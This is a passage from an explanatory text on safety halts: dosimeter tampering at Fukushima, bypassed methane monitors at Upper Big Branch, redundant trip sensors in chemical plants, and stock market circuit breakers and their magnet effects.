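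Dose estimates from late measurements also depend on when the person is assumed to have inhaled the material. Radioactive iodine loses half its activity every eight days, so a measurement in April has to be scaled up to estimate the intake in March. For seven of the workers, specialists assumed an intake on 11 March and over the next few days, according to *No evidence of thyroid consequences in seven nuclear workers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant accident*. If the true date was eight days later, decay alone would make the estimate double the true value. Assuming an early date was cautious, because too late a date would have made the doses look too small.

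Dosimeters were no longer scarce by December 2011, but on the first of that month the foreman of a subcontractor called Build-Up told workers about to enter a high-radiation area to put lead covers on theirs. The workers collected their dosimeters at the plant as usual and fitted the covers in a company vehicle, where they had to rip open their protective suits to reach the devices, according to *TEPCO subcontractor used lead to fake dosimeter readings at Fukushima plant*. *Hazards of agency work* (2012), by the IUF, an international federation of trade unions, adds that workers who refused faced losing their jobs.

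A newspaper, the Asahi Shimbun, exposed the cover-up more than seven months later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan investigating if Fukushima workers hid radiation exposure* (2012), Build-Up's president said another executive had admitted telling nine workers to use the shields but claimed it happened only once. TEPCO and a related company tested the covers and found that they lowered readings by about 30%, according to a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, SEJ (2012). At that rate, a worker who wore the cover all year could receive 71 mSv before the record showed 50 mSv.

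A cover like Build-Up's lowers a dosimeter's reading by about 30%, which is less than the 33% error that the IAEA's guidance accepts near the limit. An inspector who looked only at a yearly total could not tell a covered dosimeter from an uncovered one that happened to read low. The labour ministry searched for similar cases by checking, among other things, for electronic readings below half the expected dose. That check alone would probably have missed a cover like Build-Up's, because the reading would still be about 70% of the dose.

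### Why people keep incidents off the record

Build-Up's lead covers were an unauthorised bypass, like disabling a methane monitor in a mine. The motive is easy to see, because Japanese rules took workers off the job at the dose limit, which made it harder to staff the site. A rule that acts on recorded violations penalises the people who record them, which gives them a reason not to.

Suppose an honest report leads to a halt that costs the operator *H*. An operator who hides the violation and is found out, with probability *q*, pays for the halt and a penalty *P* as well. Hiding is cheaper on average when

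*q*(*H* + *P*) < *H*

If the halt costs $100,000 and one hidden violation in ten comes to light, the penalty has to exceed $900,000 before reporting is cheaper than hiding. Regulators can rarely impose fines nine times as large as the cost of complying, and a subcontractor might go bankrupt. Raising the chance of discovery is usually more practical. If half of hidden violations come to light, the penalty only has to exceed $100,000.

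Hiding incidents also weakens a rule that counts them. If the managers of a chemical plant with the bad rate record only half of its incidents, the chance of at least one recorded incident in a year falls from 70% to 45%, and the chance of two or more falls from 34% to 12%. An equally dangerous plant that reports every incident is then nearly three times as likely to be halted by a limit of two incidents a year.

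In the United States, an employer generally has to record a workplace injury that needs medical treatment but not one that needs only first aid. A cut closed with an adhesive strip instead of stitches can therefore stay out of the count without anyone falsifying a record. Workers also have reasons not to report injuries, especially where a whole crew loses a bonus when one member reports an injury. Researchers who compared American employers' injury logs with medical and compensation records found many injuries missing from the logs.

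Such comparisons can also be used to estimate how many injuries appear on neither list. Suppose a factory's log contains 60 injuries, a nearby clinic treated 50 people hurt there, and 30 injuries are on both lists. The log includes 30 of the clinic's 50 cases, or 60%. If it includes the same share of all injuries, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, so 40 are missing from the log, and 20 of those are on neither list. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. But serious injuries are more likely to appear on both, which makes the log look more complete than it is, so the true total is probably higher.

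The FAA has tried to remove the penalty for reporting. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can send a confidential report to NASA within ten days, and the FAA will generally not impose a penalty for the violation. Crimes and accidents fall outside the scheme. Through these reports, the FAA learns about mistakes that no inspector would have seen.

Protected reporting is hard to combine with a halting threshold. If a protected report counts towards the threshold, the person who sends it may still shut down their own employer, so the promise not to punish them does less to encourage reporting. If it does not count, the threshold leaves out some of the best evidence. One compromise is to count the incident but protect the individual. This works better for an airline with thousands of pilots than for a subcontractor with nine workers, where everybody can guess who reported. For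 radiation doses, it might do more good to keep paying workers who reach the limit. That would remove the worker's reason to hide a dose, though it would give the employer another reason to hide it.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to name one instrument in advance. In the opening example, that cuts missed trips from 52% to 31%, and the only extra work is agreeing on which instrument to use. People may then ignore the second instrument, but it is still useful as a check if the rule also sets how large a difference between the two requires an investigation. The Japanese ministry did something like this when it examined cases in which the electronic dosimeter read at least 15% higher than the passive badge, a possible sign that someone had shielded the badge.

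Calibration against a common source corrects instruments that always read high or low. ISO's *Radiological protection* (2024) sets out criteria for periodic tests in which a testing body exposes badges from different laboratories to known doses and compares the results. But a badge that passes under a well-aimed laboratory beam can still read low on a worker who spends the day with their back to the source. Specialists can correct for a particular workplace by measuring the energy and direction of its radiation. According to IAEA guidance, this takes time and money, so it is likely to be worthwhile only where doses regularly come near the limit.

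Treating a missing or off-scale reading as a violation removes the incentive to lose data. The Basel Committee does this when a bank can't produce its figures for a day. At Chernobyl, such a rule would have called for withdrawing people when a needle reached the top of the scale, instead of reporting that maximum as the reading. The rule also halts the activity needlessly whenever an instrument breaks, and these halts will be frequent if the operator keeps too few spares.

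In a large accident, a strict rule could be unacceptable. Fukushima had 320 working dosimeters, so such a rule would have sent many emergency workers away while the reactors still needed cooling. A less drastic rule would replace a missing reading with a deliberately high estimate, such as twice the highest dose measured in the same area that day. Work could then continue, and the employer would still have a reason to find more dosimeters, because each estimate would use up part of a worker's yearly allowance. This would also disadvantage workers, who would reach the limit sooner because of doses they may never have received.

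Independent auditors can check measurements when the operator has a motive not to find a problem, as the IAEA has done for the external doses of workers at Fukushima Daiichi in its review of the release of treated water into the sea. But even an accurate laboratory measures only the dose that reached the dosimeter, and can't tell whether lead was covering it. Inspectors have to visit workers on the job without warning to catch that. If they visit one shift in twenty at random, a company that covers its dosimeters on 50 shifts has a 92% chance of being caught at least once, but the chance is only 5% if it does so on a single day, as Build-Up's executive claimed.

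## How industrial safety systems carry out a halt

When pressure in a chemical plant is rising quickly, nobody may have time to order a halt, so plants usually leave it to a safety instrumented system, which is equipment built only for that purpose. IEC 61511 is the international standard for these systems in the process industries. Perez explains that such standards cover which conditions a system must recognise, how it must respond and how reliable it must be.

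### From the sensor to the valve

Suppose the pressure in a tank must never exceed 12 bar, and engineers have calculated a trip point of 10 bar. A sensor on the tank converts the pressure into an electric current, from 4 milliamps at the bottom of its range to 20 milliamps at the top. A small computer called the logic solver compares this current with the trip point several times a second.

While the pressure is normal, the logic solver powers an electromagnet that keeps compressed air in the mechanism of a valve on the feed pipe. The air holds the valve open against a spring. At 10 bar the logic solver cuts the power, the air escapes, and the spring shuts the valve. The pressure then falls, but the valve stays shut because the logic solver keeps the power off until an operator resets it.

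The shutdown valve needs power to stay open, so it closes if a fire burns through the cable or the air supply fails. If it needed power to close, a cut cable would leave the plant running without protection, and the fault might go unnoticed until the pressure rose. Engineers call the safer design "de-energise to trip". Perez notes that most of the industry uses it, although IEC 61511 does not require it. The same principle applies to the sensor, whose lowest valid reading is 4 milliamps, so a current of zero indicates a broken wire rather than an empty tank.

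American mining rules apply this principle to methane monitors, which sit on coal-cutting machines and shut off the machines' power when gas builds up. In coal mines, a monitor must also stop the machine when the monitor itself is not working properly, according to FindLaw's *Methane monitors*. In other kinds of mine, the monitor must stop the machine when a sensor loses power, according to J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of compliance guides.

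Faini (2011), in *Executive Summary of Investigation of Machine-Mounted Methane Monitors*, describes a monitor that uses a 12-volt supply to hold a relay closed. The machine can run only while the relay is closed. When the monitor trips, it disconnects the supply, which opens the relay and stops the machine. Faini's laboratory tested monitors from the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010. Two monitors of this model arrived with water in their sensors and could no longer measure methane, but both had failed in the position that keeps a machine from running.

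If a safety system is designed to act when it loses power, every interruption in the supply halts the plant. Where an unnecessary halt could kill someone, designers may instead choose a system that needs power to act. For example, flooding a room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire can suffocate the people inside, so systems that do this often need power to act and have a backup battery and a circuit that checks the cable.

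A false trip can also reveal sabotage. Perez reports that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had shut the plant down by accident.

### One sensor, two or three

Some failures leave the power on and the readings normal. A pressure sensor can stick at 6 bar, or a valve that has stood open for a year can seize. Engineers call these dangerous undetected failures, because they stay hidden until the system has to trip or a technician tests the equipment.

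Suppose a sensor has 2 such failures per million hours, and a technician tests it once a year and repairs any fault. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance that the sensor has failed rises from zero just after one test to 0.000002 × 8,760, or 0.0175, just before the next. The average over the year is half that, or about 0.0088, and engineers call this average the probability of failure on demand. If the pressure reaches the trip point once every ten years, this sensor will miss a trip about once in 1,100 years.

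A second sensor helps if either one can trip the plant, an arrangement called "one of two". A missed trip then requires both to have failed. With λ for the failure rate and *T* for the time between tests, the probabilities are approximately:

- one of one: λ*T*/2 = 0.0088
- one of two: (λ*T*)²/3 = 0.0001
- two of three: (λ*T*)² = 0.0003

Squaring 0.0088 would slightly underestimate the probability for a one-of-two system, because both sensors are most likely to be in a failed state at the same time of year, in the weeks before the test. A two-of-three system halts the plant when at least two of its three sensors signal for a halt, so any two failed sensors can prevent one. Three sensors make three different pairs, so the probability that the system fails to halt the plant is three times the figure for a one-of-two system.

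Plants accept that higher figure because two-of-three voting prevents most false trips. Suppose each sensor sends a false signal once in ten years. A one-of-two system will trip falsely about once in five years, since either sensor can cause a halt. In a two-of-three system, one false signal doesn't cause a halt, and a technician can repair the sensor while the plant keeps running. Requiring both of two sensors to agree would also prevent most false trips, but it would double the chance of a missed trip compared with a single sensor. The employer who kept the lower of two dosimeter readings was in effect using this rule.

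These figures assume that sensors fail independently, but one technician may miscalibrate all of them, or the same dirt may clog them. If 5% of failures affect every sensor at once, these shared failures add 0.05 × 0.0088, or about 0.0004, to the probability of a missed trip, however many sensors there are. The table assumes that the same 5% applies to false signals and that repairs take a day.

| Arrangement | Missed trips per demand, if all failures are independent | Missed trips per demand, if 5% are shared | False trips |
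|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | One in 10 years |
| One of two | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | One in 5 years |
| One of three | 0.000001 | 0.0004 | One in 3 years |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | One in 200 years |

Going from one sensor to two still makes a missed trip about 16 times less likely. If failures were independent, adding a third sensor in a one-of-three system would make a missed trip about 75 times less likely again, but with shared failures the third sensor only reduces the probability from 0.0005 to 0.0004. The 5% is a rough figure that engineers usually choose by judgement from a range of about 1% to 10%.

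The Upper Big Branch monitors, which were supposed to cut the power at 2% methane, show what a shared fault can look like. Before calibration, two monitors of one make cut it in a test gas containing about 2.1% methane, but three of another make tripped only at 2.64%, 3.00% and 3.00%. A machine carrying those three with two-of-three voting would have kept running until methane reached 3.00%. The monitors had been through an explosion, which may have caused some of the error, but all three erred in the same direction.

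Using sensors of different makes reduces the risk from shared failures, as does testing them at different times. If technicians test each of two sensors once a year, six months apart, and check the other whenever one is faulty, a shared failure stays hidden for at most six months instead of a year. This halves its contribution to the chance that the system fails to halt when needed, and requires little more than planning.

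Extra sensors can't make up for an unreliable valve. If the feed valve fails as often as one sensor, a system with one of each has a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0175. A second sensor reduces it to 0.0093, and a third to 0.0092. With two sensors, adding a second valve in the same pipe would reduce it to about 0.001, so once a system has two sensors, the money is better spent on a second valve than on a third sensor.

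### Stopping in the right order

A machine can be dangerous while it stops. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes between cutting the power at once (stop category 0) and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power (category 1). A controlled stop can be quicker, because a motor that still has power can brake a large saw blade within seconds, while a blade that has lost power may coast for a minute. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority used a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts of its escalators, which slowed the steps over as much as 60 inches (about 1.5 metres).

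In a chemical plant, cutting the power to everything can cause an accident. Suppose a reactor runs a reaction that gives off heat, while a pump circulates cooling water and a stirrer keeps the mixture even. A total power cut stops the feed, but it also stops the pump and the stirrer. The material already inside keeps reacting and gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction, until the pressure may burst the vessel. The safe sequence is to close the feed, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, and only then switch off the rest.

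Engineers therefore have to choose the safe position separately for each part. When the power fails, one spring should close the feed valve and another should open the cooling-water valve. A stirrer has no safe position without power, so the plant needs either backup power for it or a chemical that operators can inject to stop the reaction.

The automatic shutdown worked at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011, stopping all three running reactors when the earthquake struck. But just after a shutdown, nuclear fuel still produces about 6% of the heat it produces at full power, and it needs cooling for a long time. The tsunami arrived less than an hour after the earthquake and knocked out most of the power for cooling, and the fuel in all three reactors melted.

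American law also allows time for a safe shutdown. Under the workplace safety statute, a court that orders people out of a dangerous plant can't exclude those needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner", according to Perez.

### Wiring around a methane monitor

Operators sometimes have a good reason to disable a halt, such as testing a sensor without shutting down the plant. In a two-of-three system, a technician can disconnect one sensor while the other two keep monitoring. With a single sensor, one day of bypass a year adds 1/365, or 0.0027, to the probability of a missed trip, raising it by nearly a third from 0.0088. A bypass is most dangerous when the operator uses it to continue production.

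Methane explodes when it makes up between about 5% and 15% of the air, and US coal mines must act well below that range. *Actions for excessive methane*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets two limits for working areas. At 1.0%, electrical equipment must be turned off, except for gas-monitoring systems that can't cause a spark, and miners may only improve the ventilation until the level falls below 1.0%. At 1.5%, everyone must leave except a few people, such as those correcting the problem. The methane monitor on a mining machine gives a warning at 1.0% but doesn't cut the power automatically until 2.0%, so the first halt depends on a person seeing the warning. In a case before FMSHRC, the federal commission that hears mine-safety disputes, the worker responsible for cutting the power could not see the mine's warning light.

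In February 2010, two months before the explosion at Upper Big Branch, managers ordered an electrician to wire around the methane monitor on a continuous miner, a machine that cuts coal with a rotating drum. *Massey shut off methane detectors at deadly mine* (Davidson, 2010) reports that the mine's owner, Massey Energy, confirmed the incident but said that the monitor was faulty and that the company wanted to move the machine. NPR's *Massey Miners* (2010) found that the machine went on to cut rock. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, later admitted telling miners to rewire a methane detector so that a machine could run illegally. He had also concealed other violations, and a judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of West Virginia, *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison*).

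This kind of bypass defeats the de-energise-to-trip design by supplying the missing power from another source. In the model Faini describes, connecting the relay to a permanent 15-volt supply would keep it closed however much methane the sensor detected. Two of the monitors his laboratory received had bare patches on the wires needed for this connection. The wires were not touching when the monitors arrived, so the bare patches show only that someone could have bypassed the monitors.

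Miners disagreed about how common the practice was. Most of the dozen who spoke to NPR said they had never seen it, but one counted 50 to 60 cases in 13 years. Clay Mullins, a former maintenance foreman, at first said he had seen none. He had left out a dozen or more cases because managers had wrongly told him the law allowed a machine to run for 24 hours without a working monitor, as long as somebody checked the air with a hand-held detector. Massey said it had interviewed hundreds of employees and found no such incidents.

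The February bypass was on a different machine several miles away and did not cause the explosion. In the federal investigation report, *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, Page, Watkins and colleagues concluded that the gas probably ignited at the longwall shearer, a cutter that travels along a wide face of coal. The shearer had worn bits and missing water sprays, and it was leaving hot streaks on sandstone. Its methane monitor worked, and Faini found no obvious sign of a bypass. The monitor didn't trip because too little methane reached its sensor. Most of the gas had collected in a passage behind the coal face.

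The shearer's event log shows that an operator hit the emergency stop by remote control just before 3 p.m., probably because gas had already caught fire. About two minutes later the flame reached a larger pocket of gas, which exploded and set off coal dust throughout that part of the mine. MSHA, the federal mine regulator, found that enough crushed rock spread over the coal dust would have kept the explosion small. The automatic and manual halts both worked, but they could not make up for poor ventilation and the large amount of fuel in the mine.

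### The alarm on Deepwater Horizon

Fifteen days after the mine explosion, gas from an oil well exploded on Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that managers had kept its general alarm "inhibited". Detectors still sent readings to the rig's computers, but a high reading did not set off the general alarm. Someone on the bridge had to sound it by hand. Williams understood that managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

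The rig's owner, Transocean, replied that any of hundreds of local alarms could set off the general alarm over something minor, and that repeated false alarms make a rig less safe. This concern was reasonable, since people who are woken every week by false alarms may stop getting up. But inhibiting the general alarm also removed the automatic warning of real danger. Voting between detectors could have prevented most of the false alarms while keeping that warning. The gas reached the rig only minutes before it exploded, so nobody knows how many lives an earlier alarm would have saved.

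Well-run plants control bypasses with a written permit, a time limit and a visible display. The permit lists the bypassed sensor, the reason and what will replace the missing protection. Someone who isn't responsible for that day's output should approve it. When the time runs out, the system should restore the protection automatically, because people forget. Until then, the display in the control room stays lit so that the next shift knows which protection is missing.

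The imaginary rule at Upper Big Branch had some of these features, including a time limit and a hand-held detector, which probably made it sound believable. It did not require anyone outside the mine's management to approve each bypass, or a record that an inspector could check. NPR reported that replacing a faulty monitor took only a couple of hours if the mine had a spare. Keeping spares in stock would therefore have removed most of the temptation to bypass a monitor.

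### When people have to press the button

Pilots break off only about 3% of unstable approaches and go around, according to Blajev and Curtis's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation. The Foundation adds that about 4% of all approaches are unstable, so in 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable and pilots break off about 12 of those.

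The rule does identify the more dangerous landings. Aviation Week's *Checklist* describes a study by the Foundation of 16 years of runway excursions, accidents in which an aircraft runs off the runway. Just over half followed a fully stable approach, and the rest followed an unstable one. If 4% of approaches were unstable throughout those years, an unstable approach was about 20 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion.

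Even so, excursions are so rare that a pilot can continue hundreds of unstable approaches without one. Every safe landing then looks like evidence that the rule is too strict. A go-around also uses fuel and delays arrival, which the pilot notices at once, and it carries some danger of its own. CAAS's *To Go-Around or Not to Go-Around*, a workshop flyer from Singapore's aviation authority, acknowledges that danger and says the industry's efforts to improve compliance have had little effect.

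Many companies in dangerous industries give every worker "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. American law gives workers less authority. According to Perez, federal rules leave the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to "qualified operators", while other employees may only refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a refinery fire in 2012, California began allowing any refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit to order one.

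The right to stop work is worth little if people can lose their jobs for using it. MSHA found that a senior official at Upper Big Branch suspended a foreman who had held up production for an hour or two to fix safety problems. When another foreman stopped work to repair the ventilation, the president of the Massey subsidiary that ran the mine threatened to get rid of the whole crew. Miners could complain anonymously to a federal hotline, but in about four years MSHA received no complaint about conditions underground. A company could check whether its stop-work authority works in practice by tracking how often people use it and what happens to them afterwards.

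### When judgement is worth the risk

There is still a good case for leaving some halts to people. When an airliner's engine-fire warning goes off, the pilots decide whether to shut the engine down, because fire sensors sometimes give false warnings and because losing thrust just after take-off can be more dangerous than letting the engine burn for a few more seconds.

Whether a person does better than an automatic halt depends on how well that person can tell real warnings from false ones. Suppose a sensor gives 50 false warnings for every real one. An automatic system halts every time. An operator who recognises nine in ten of the false warnings, but also dismisses one in ten of the real ones, avoids 45 unnecessary halts at the price of a tenth of a missed one. With *F* and *M* again as the costs of a false and a missed trip, the operator is the better choice if

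0.1*M* < 45*F*

or if a missed trip costs less than 450 times as much as a false one. In the reactor example, where it could cost a thousand times as much, the halt should be automatic. If the operator responded to only 3% of real warnings, as pilots do with unstable approaches, the limit would fall to about 50 times, even if that operator never halted the plant unnecessarily.

Many plants combine the two by setting an alarm below the automatic trip point. In the tank example, an alarm at 9 bar would give the operator a chance to reduce the feed and avoid an expensive shutdown. If the operator hesitates or misjudges, the valve still closes at 10 bar. The coal-mine rule works similarly: a person must act at 1.0% methane, and the machine acts at 2.0%. This arrangement works only if there is enough time between the two levels for somebody to respond. If the pressure can rise from 9 to 10 bar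 in three seconds, the operator will not have time to prevent the shutdown.

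## Stock market circuit breakers and behaviour near a threshold

Share prices may fall faster as they approach the level that triggers a trading halt, because traders know the rule and have a reason to sell before the halt stops them. Economists call this the magnet effect, and they disagree about how often it happens.

### What a market-wide halt is for

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. Many people blamed program trading, in which computers send large batches of orders, for making the crash worse. Investors who had bought shares with borrowed money had to find cash at once, and their brokers needed loans from banks that could not tell which brokers were still solvent. Orders also arrived faster than the exchanges could handle them, so sellers often didn't know what price they would get.

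A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady argued the following January that the disorder had itself acted as an unplanned halt. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the American exchanges, quotes the task force's preference for planned halts over "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

A planned halt gives banks time to arrange credit and brokers time to clear their backlog. It also gives investors time to find out whether the news justifies the price. This matters most for possible buyers, who may need longer to decide than frightened sellers, who can act in seconds. But if bad news justifies a 10% fall, a halt at 7% only delays the rest, so further falls after the reopening don't prove that the halt failed.

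### The American rules step by step

The current rules halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% below its previous day's close. If it closed yesterday at 5,000, today's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The first two halt trading for 15 minutes and the third closes the market for the rest of the day, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close, only the 20% threshold applies. The 7% and 13% thresholds can each halt trading only once a day, so trading continues if the index recovers after a 7% halt and then falls through 7% again.

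A computer checks the index every second and alerts the exchanges when the index crosses a threshold. Futures on the index, which are contracts to buy or sell it at a later date, trade on a separate exchange, CME. In March 2020, CME's staff halted futures trading manually after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during these delays.

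Trading in each share restarts with an auction. During the halt, the exchange collects orders, then finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers will pay up to $52 for 100 shares, $51 for another 200 and $50 for another 300, while sellers will accept $49 for 200 shares, $50 for another 200 and $51 for another 300. At $50, buyers want 600 shares and sellers offer 400, so 400 change hands, more than at any other price. All of these trades happen at $50, so a seller gains little by sending an order before the others.

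The exchanges needed several attempts to find levels they were happy with.

| Adopted | Trip points | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | The index grew, so each level became a smaller percentage |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | Both levels tripped on 27 October 1997, in a fall of 7.2% |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow | No halt in May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% within minutes |
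| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500 | |

As the index rises, a smaller percentage fall triggers a limit set in points. By January 1997, the original 250-point limit was equivalent to a fall of less than 4%. The 350-point limit that replaced it went from 5.4% to 4.5% in nine months, and SEC staff noted that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Percentage limits avoid this problem, but they don't adjust to how volatile the market is.

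### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% level first tripped when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States, and it tripped four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

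On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. The MWCB Working Group considered preventing halts so soon after the opening but decided against it. All the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The auctions attracted a reasonable number of orders, though the five busiest trading firms accounted for a larger proportion of those orders than in normal openings.

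The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges and the industry's own regulatory body, advised by firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities, so the group was judging a system that its members and advisers ran or used. Its main evidence was that quoted prices fluctuated less after trading reopened. Prices usually settle after a volatile opening even without a halt, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the calm came from the halt.

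*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses difference-in-differences, a method designed to deal with that problem by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Using trade-by-trade data from the same four halts, it finds that volatility rose immediately after trading reopened and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that the halts helped overall. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group, also studied March 2020 and reached a more favourable result. According to its announcement, republished by DerivSource, on average returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed.

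These results are compatible if trading is volatile for the first few minutes after a halt and then calmer. An investor who has to sell as soon as trading resumes may therefore be worse off even if the halt helps the market as a whole.

### Price bands for single shares

A market-wide halt does not protect a single share whose price collapses while the index stays above the trip point. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% needed to trigger a halt, and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded at one cent. In response, the SEC introduced halts for single shares and later replaced them with a rule called limit up-limit down.

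The rule puts a moving band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5% on either side for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, exchanges are not allowed to execute a trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction. Because the band follows the price, a share that falls slowly all day may never reach its edge.

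The first serious test came on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports the SEC staff's count of 1,278 single-security halts that day, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about three each. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and have their own shares traded on an exchange.

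Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket of shares. If the fund trades at $95 while the basket is worth $100, a dealer can buy the fund, sell the shares and keep the difference. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards kept nearly half the shares that the funds held from trading at the opening. Dealers could not be sure what a basket was worth or whether they could sell it, so many funds lost the buyers who usually support their price. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, told the agency's investor committee that some funds had apparently traded far below the value of their holdings.

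Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. Still, the episode exposed a weakness in halting securities one at a time. If the price of one security depends on being able to trade another, halting the other can distort that price and trigger a second halt.

Single-share rules also trip easily when few people are trading. In Korea, an abnormal price move halts trading in a share for two minutes, and trading then restarts with an auction. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut* reports that when the Korea Exchange opened an evening session on 14 September 2026, these halts occurred 1,637 times in four hours, about four times as often as in the regular session that day. Average volatility was lower than in the daytime,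 but a small order can move the price of a thinly traded share a long way without any news about the company, so many of the halts were probably false trips.

### Why traders might rush towards a halt

Suppose a fund must raise cash by this evening. Selling everything at once would cost it 0.5% of the value, because a large order pushes the price down. If the market closes for the day first, the fund will miss its payments, at a cost of 5%. Rushing is worthwhile when

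0.05*P* > 0.005

where *P* is the probability of a closure, so the fund should rush when *P* is above 10%.

That probability depends on how close the index is to the trip point. If the index moves at random with no trend, the probability of reaching a level *d* percentage points below at some time before the close is

*P* = 2Φ(−*d*/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the index's movement over the rest of the day, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. On a turbulent day with σ at 3 points, *P* passes 10% when the index falls to about 5 points above the trip point. The fund sells, which pushes the index lower and gives a slightly more patient fund a reason to sell too.

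Whether the fund should rush depends heavily on the length of the halt. If the halt lasts only 15 minutes and getting caught in it costs 0.5%, rushing costs as much as waiting even when the halt is certain, so the fund has no reason to hurry.

In a 1994 theoretical model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders who can choose when to trade bring their orders forward as the price nears the limit that triggers a halt. This makes the price more variable and a halt more likely. If the same asset trades on a second market without the limit, some traders move there instead.

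In "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing show that the effect can arise even if nobody needs cash. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimists to hold more shares. Normally an optimist can reduce a loan bit by bit as prices fall. This is impossible during a halt, and the price may be much lower when trading resumes, so an investor with a large loan could lose everything. Optimists therefore sell before the halt, and the only buyers are pessimists, who will pay less. The approaching halt lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which brings the halt closer.

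### Why the gap between China's two levels mattered

China introduced market-wide halts at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels on the first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then withdrew the rule, which had been in force for four trading days.

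When trading resumed in China after the first halt, the index was about 2 points from a closure that would trap sellers until the next day. With σ at 3 points, the formula gives about a 50% chance of a further 2-point fall, even if nobody rushes to sell. After a 7% halt in the US, the index is 6 points from the next level, and the same formula gives about a 5% chance of reaching it. Reaching that level would also halt trading for only another 15 minutes. On these assumptions, nearly every Chinese investor who needed to sell soon had a reason to sell immediately.

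American exchanges had already had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the index triggered the first halt. Trading resumed 30 minutes later, and the index fell another 200 points within 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the common view afterwards was that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the threat of closure might all have added to the selling.

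The Chinese rule was probably not the only reason shares fell. Investors were already worried about the economy and the currency, and shares kept falling for much of January after the halts ended. Two quick trips are also poor evidence of a rush to sell, since the 50% figure shows that the second level was likely to trip anyway.

### What the studies find

A price close to a limit has usually been moving towards it fast already, so researchers need to separate that momentum from any pull by the limit. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) tried to do this using Taiwanese share prices recorded at short intervals, when each share had a daily limit of 7% in either direction. After allowing for the shares' usual patterns, they found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. This makes the result hard to apply to crashes, which involve only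 the lower limit.

Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) made a cleaner comparison. Futures on Japan's Nikkei index traded in both Osaka and Singapore, and Osaka had the stricter price limits. If a limit pulls prices towards it, the Osaka price should have dropped below the Singapore price as it neared its lower limit. They found no sign of this, although trading shifted to Singapore, as Subrahmanyam's model predicts. But investors who can trade in another market have less reason to rush, so the result may not apply to a rule that halts every market at once.

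The main American evidence on that kind of rule comes from March 2020. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC had proposed raising the first American level to 10%, citing signs from China that selling intensified near the 7% level. The MWCB Working Group rejected the proposal, noting that the index fell 6.1% and no further on 11 March, and that on the four halt days it fell well past 7% after trading resumed. If people had been selling only to beat the halt, the price should have bounced back after it ended.

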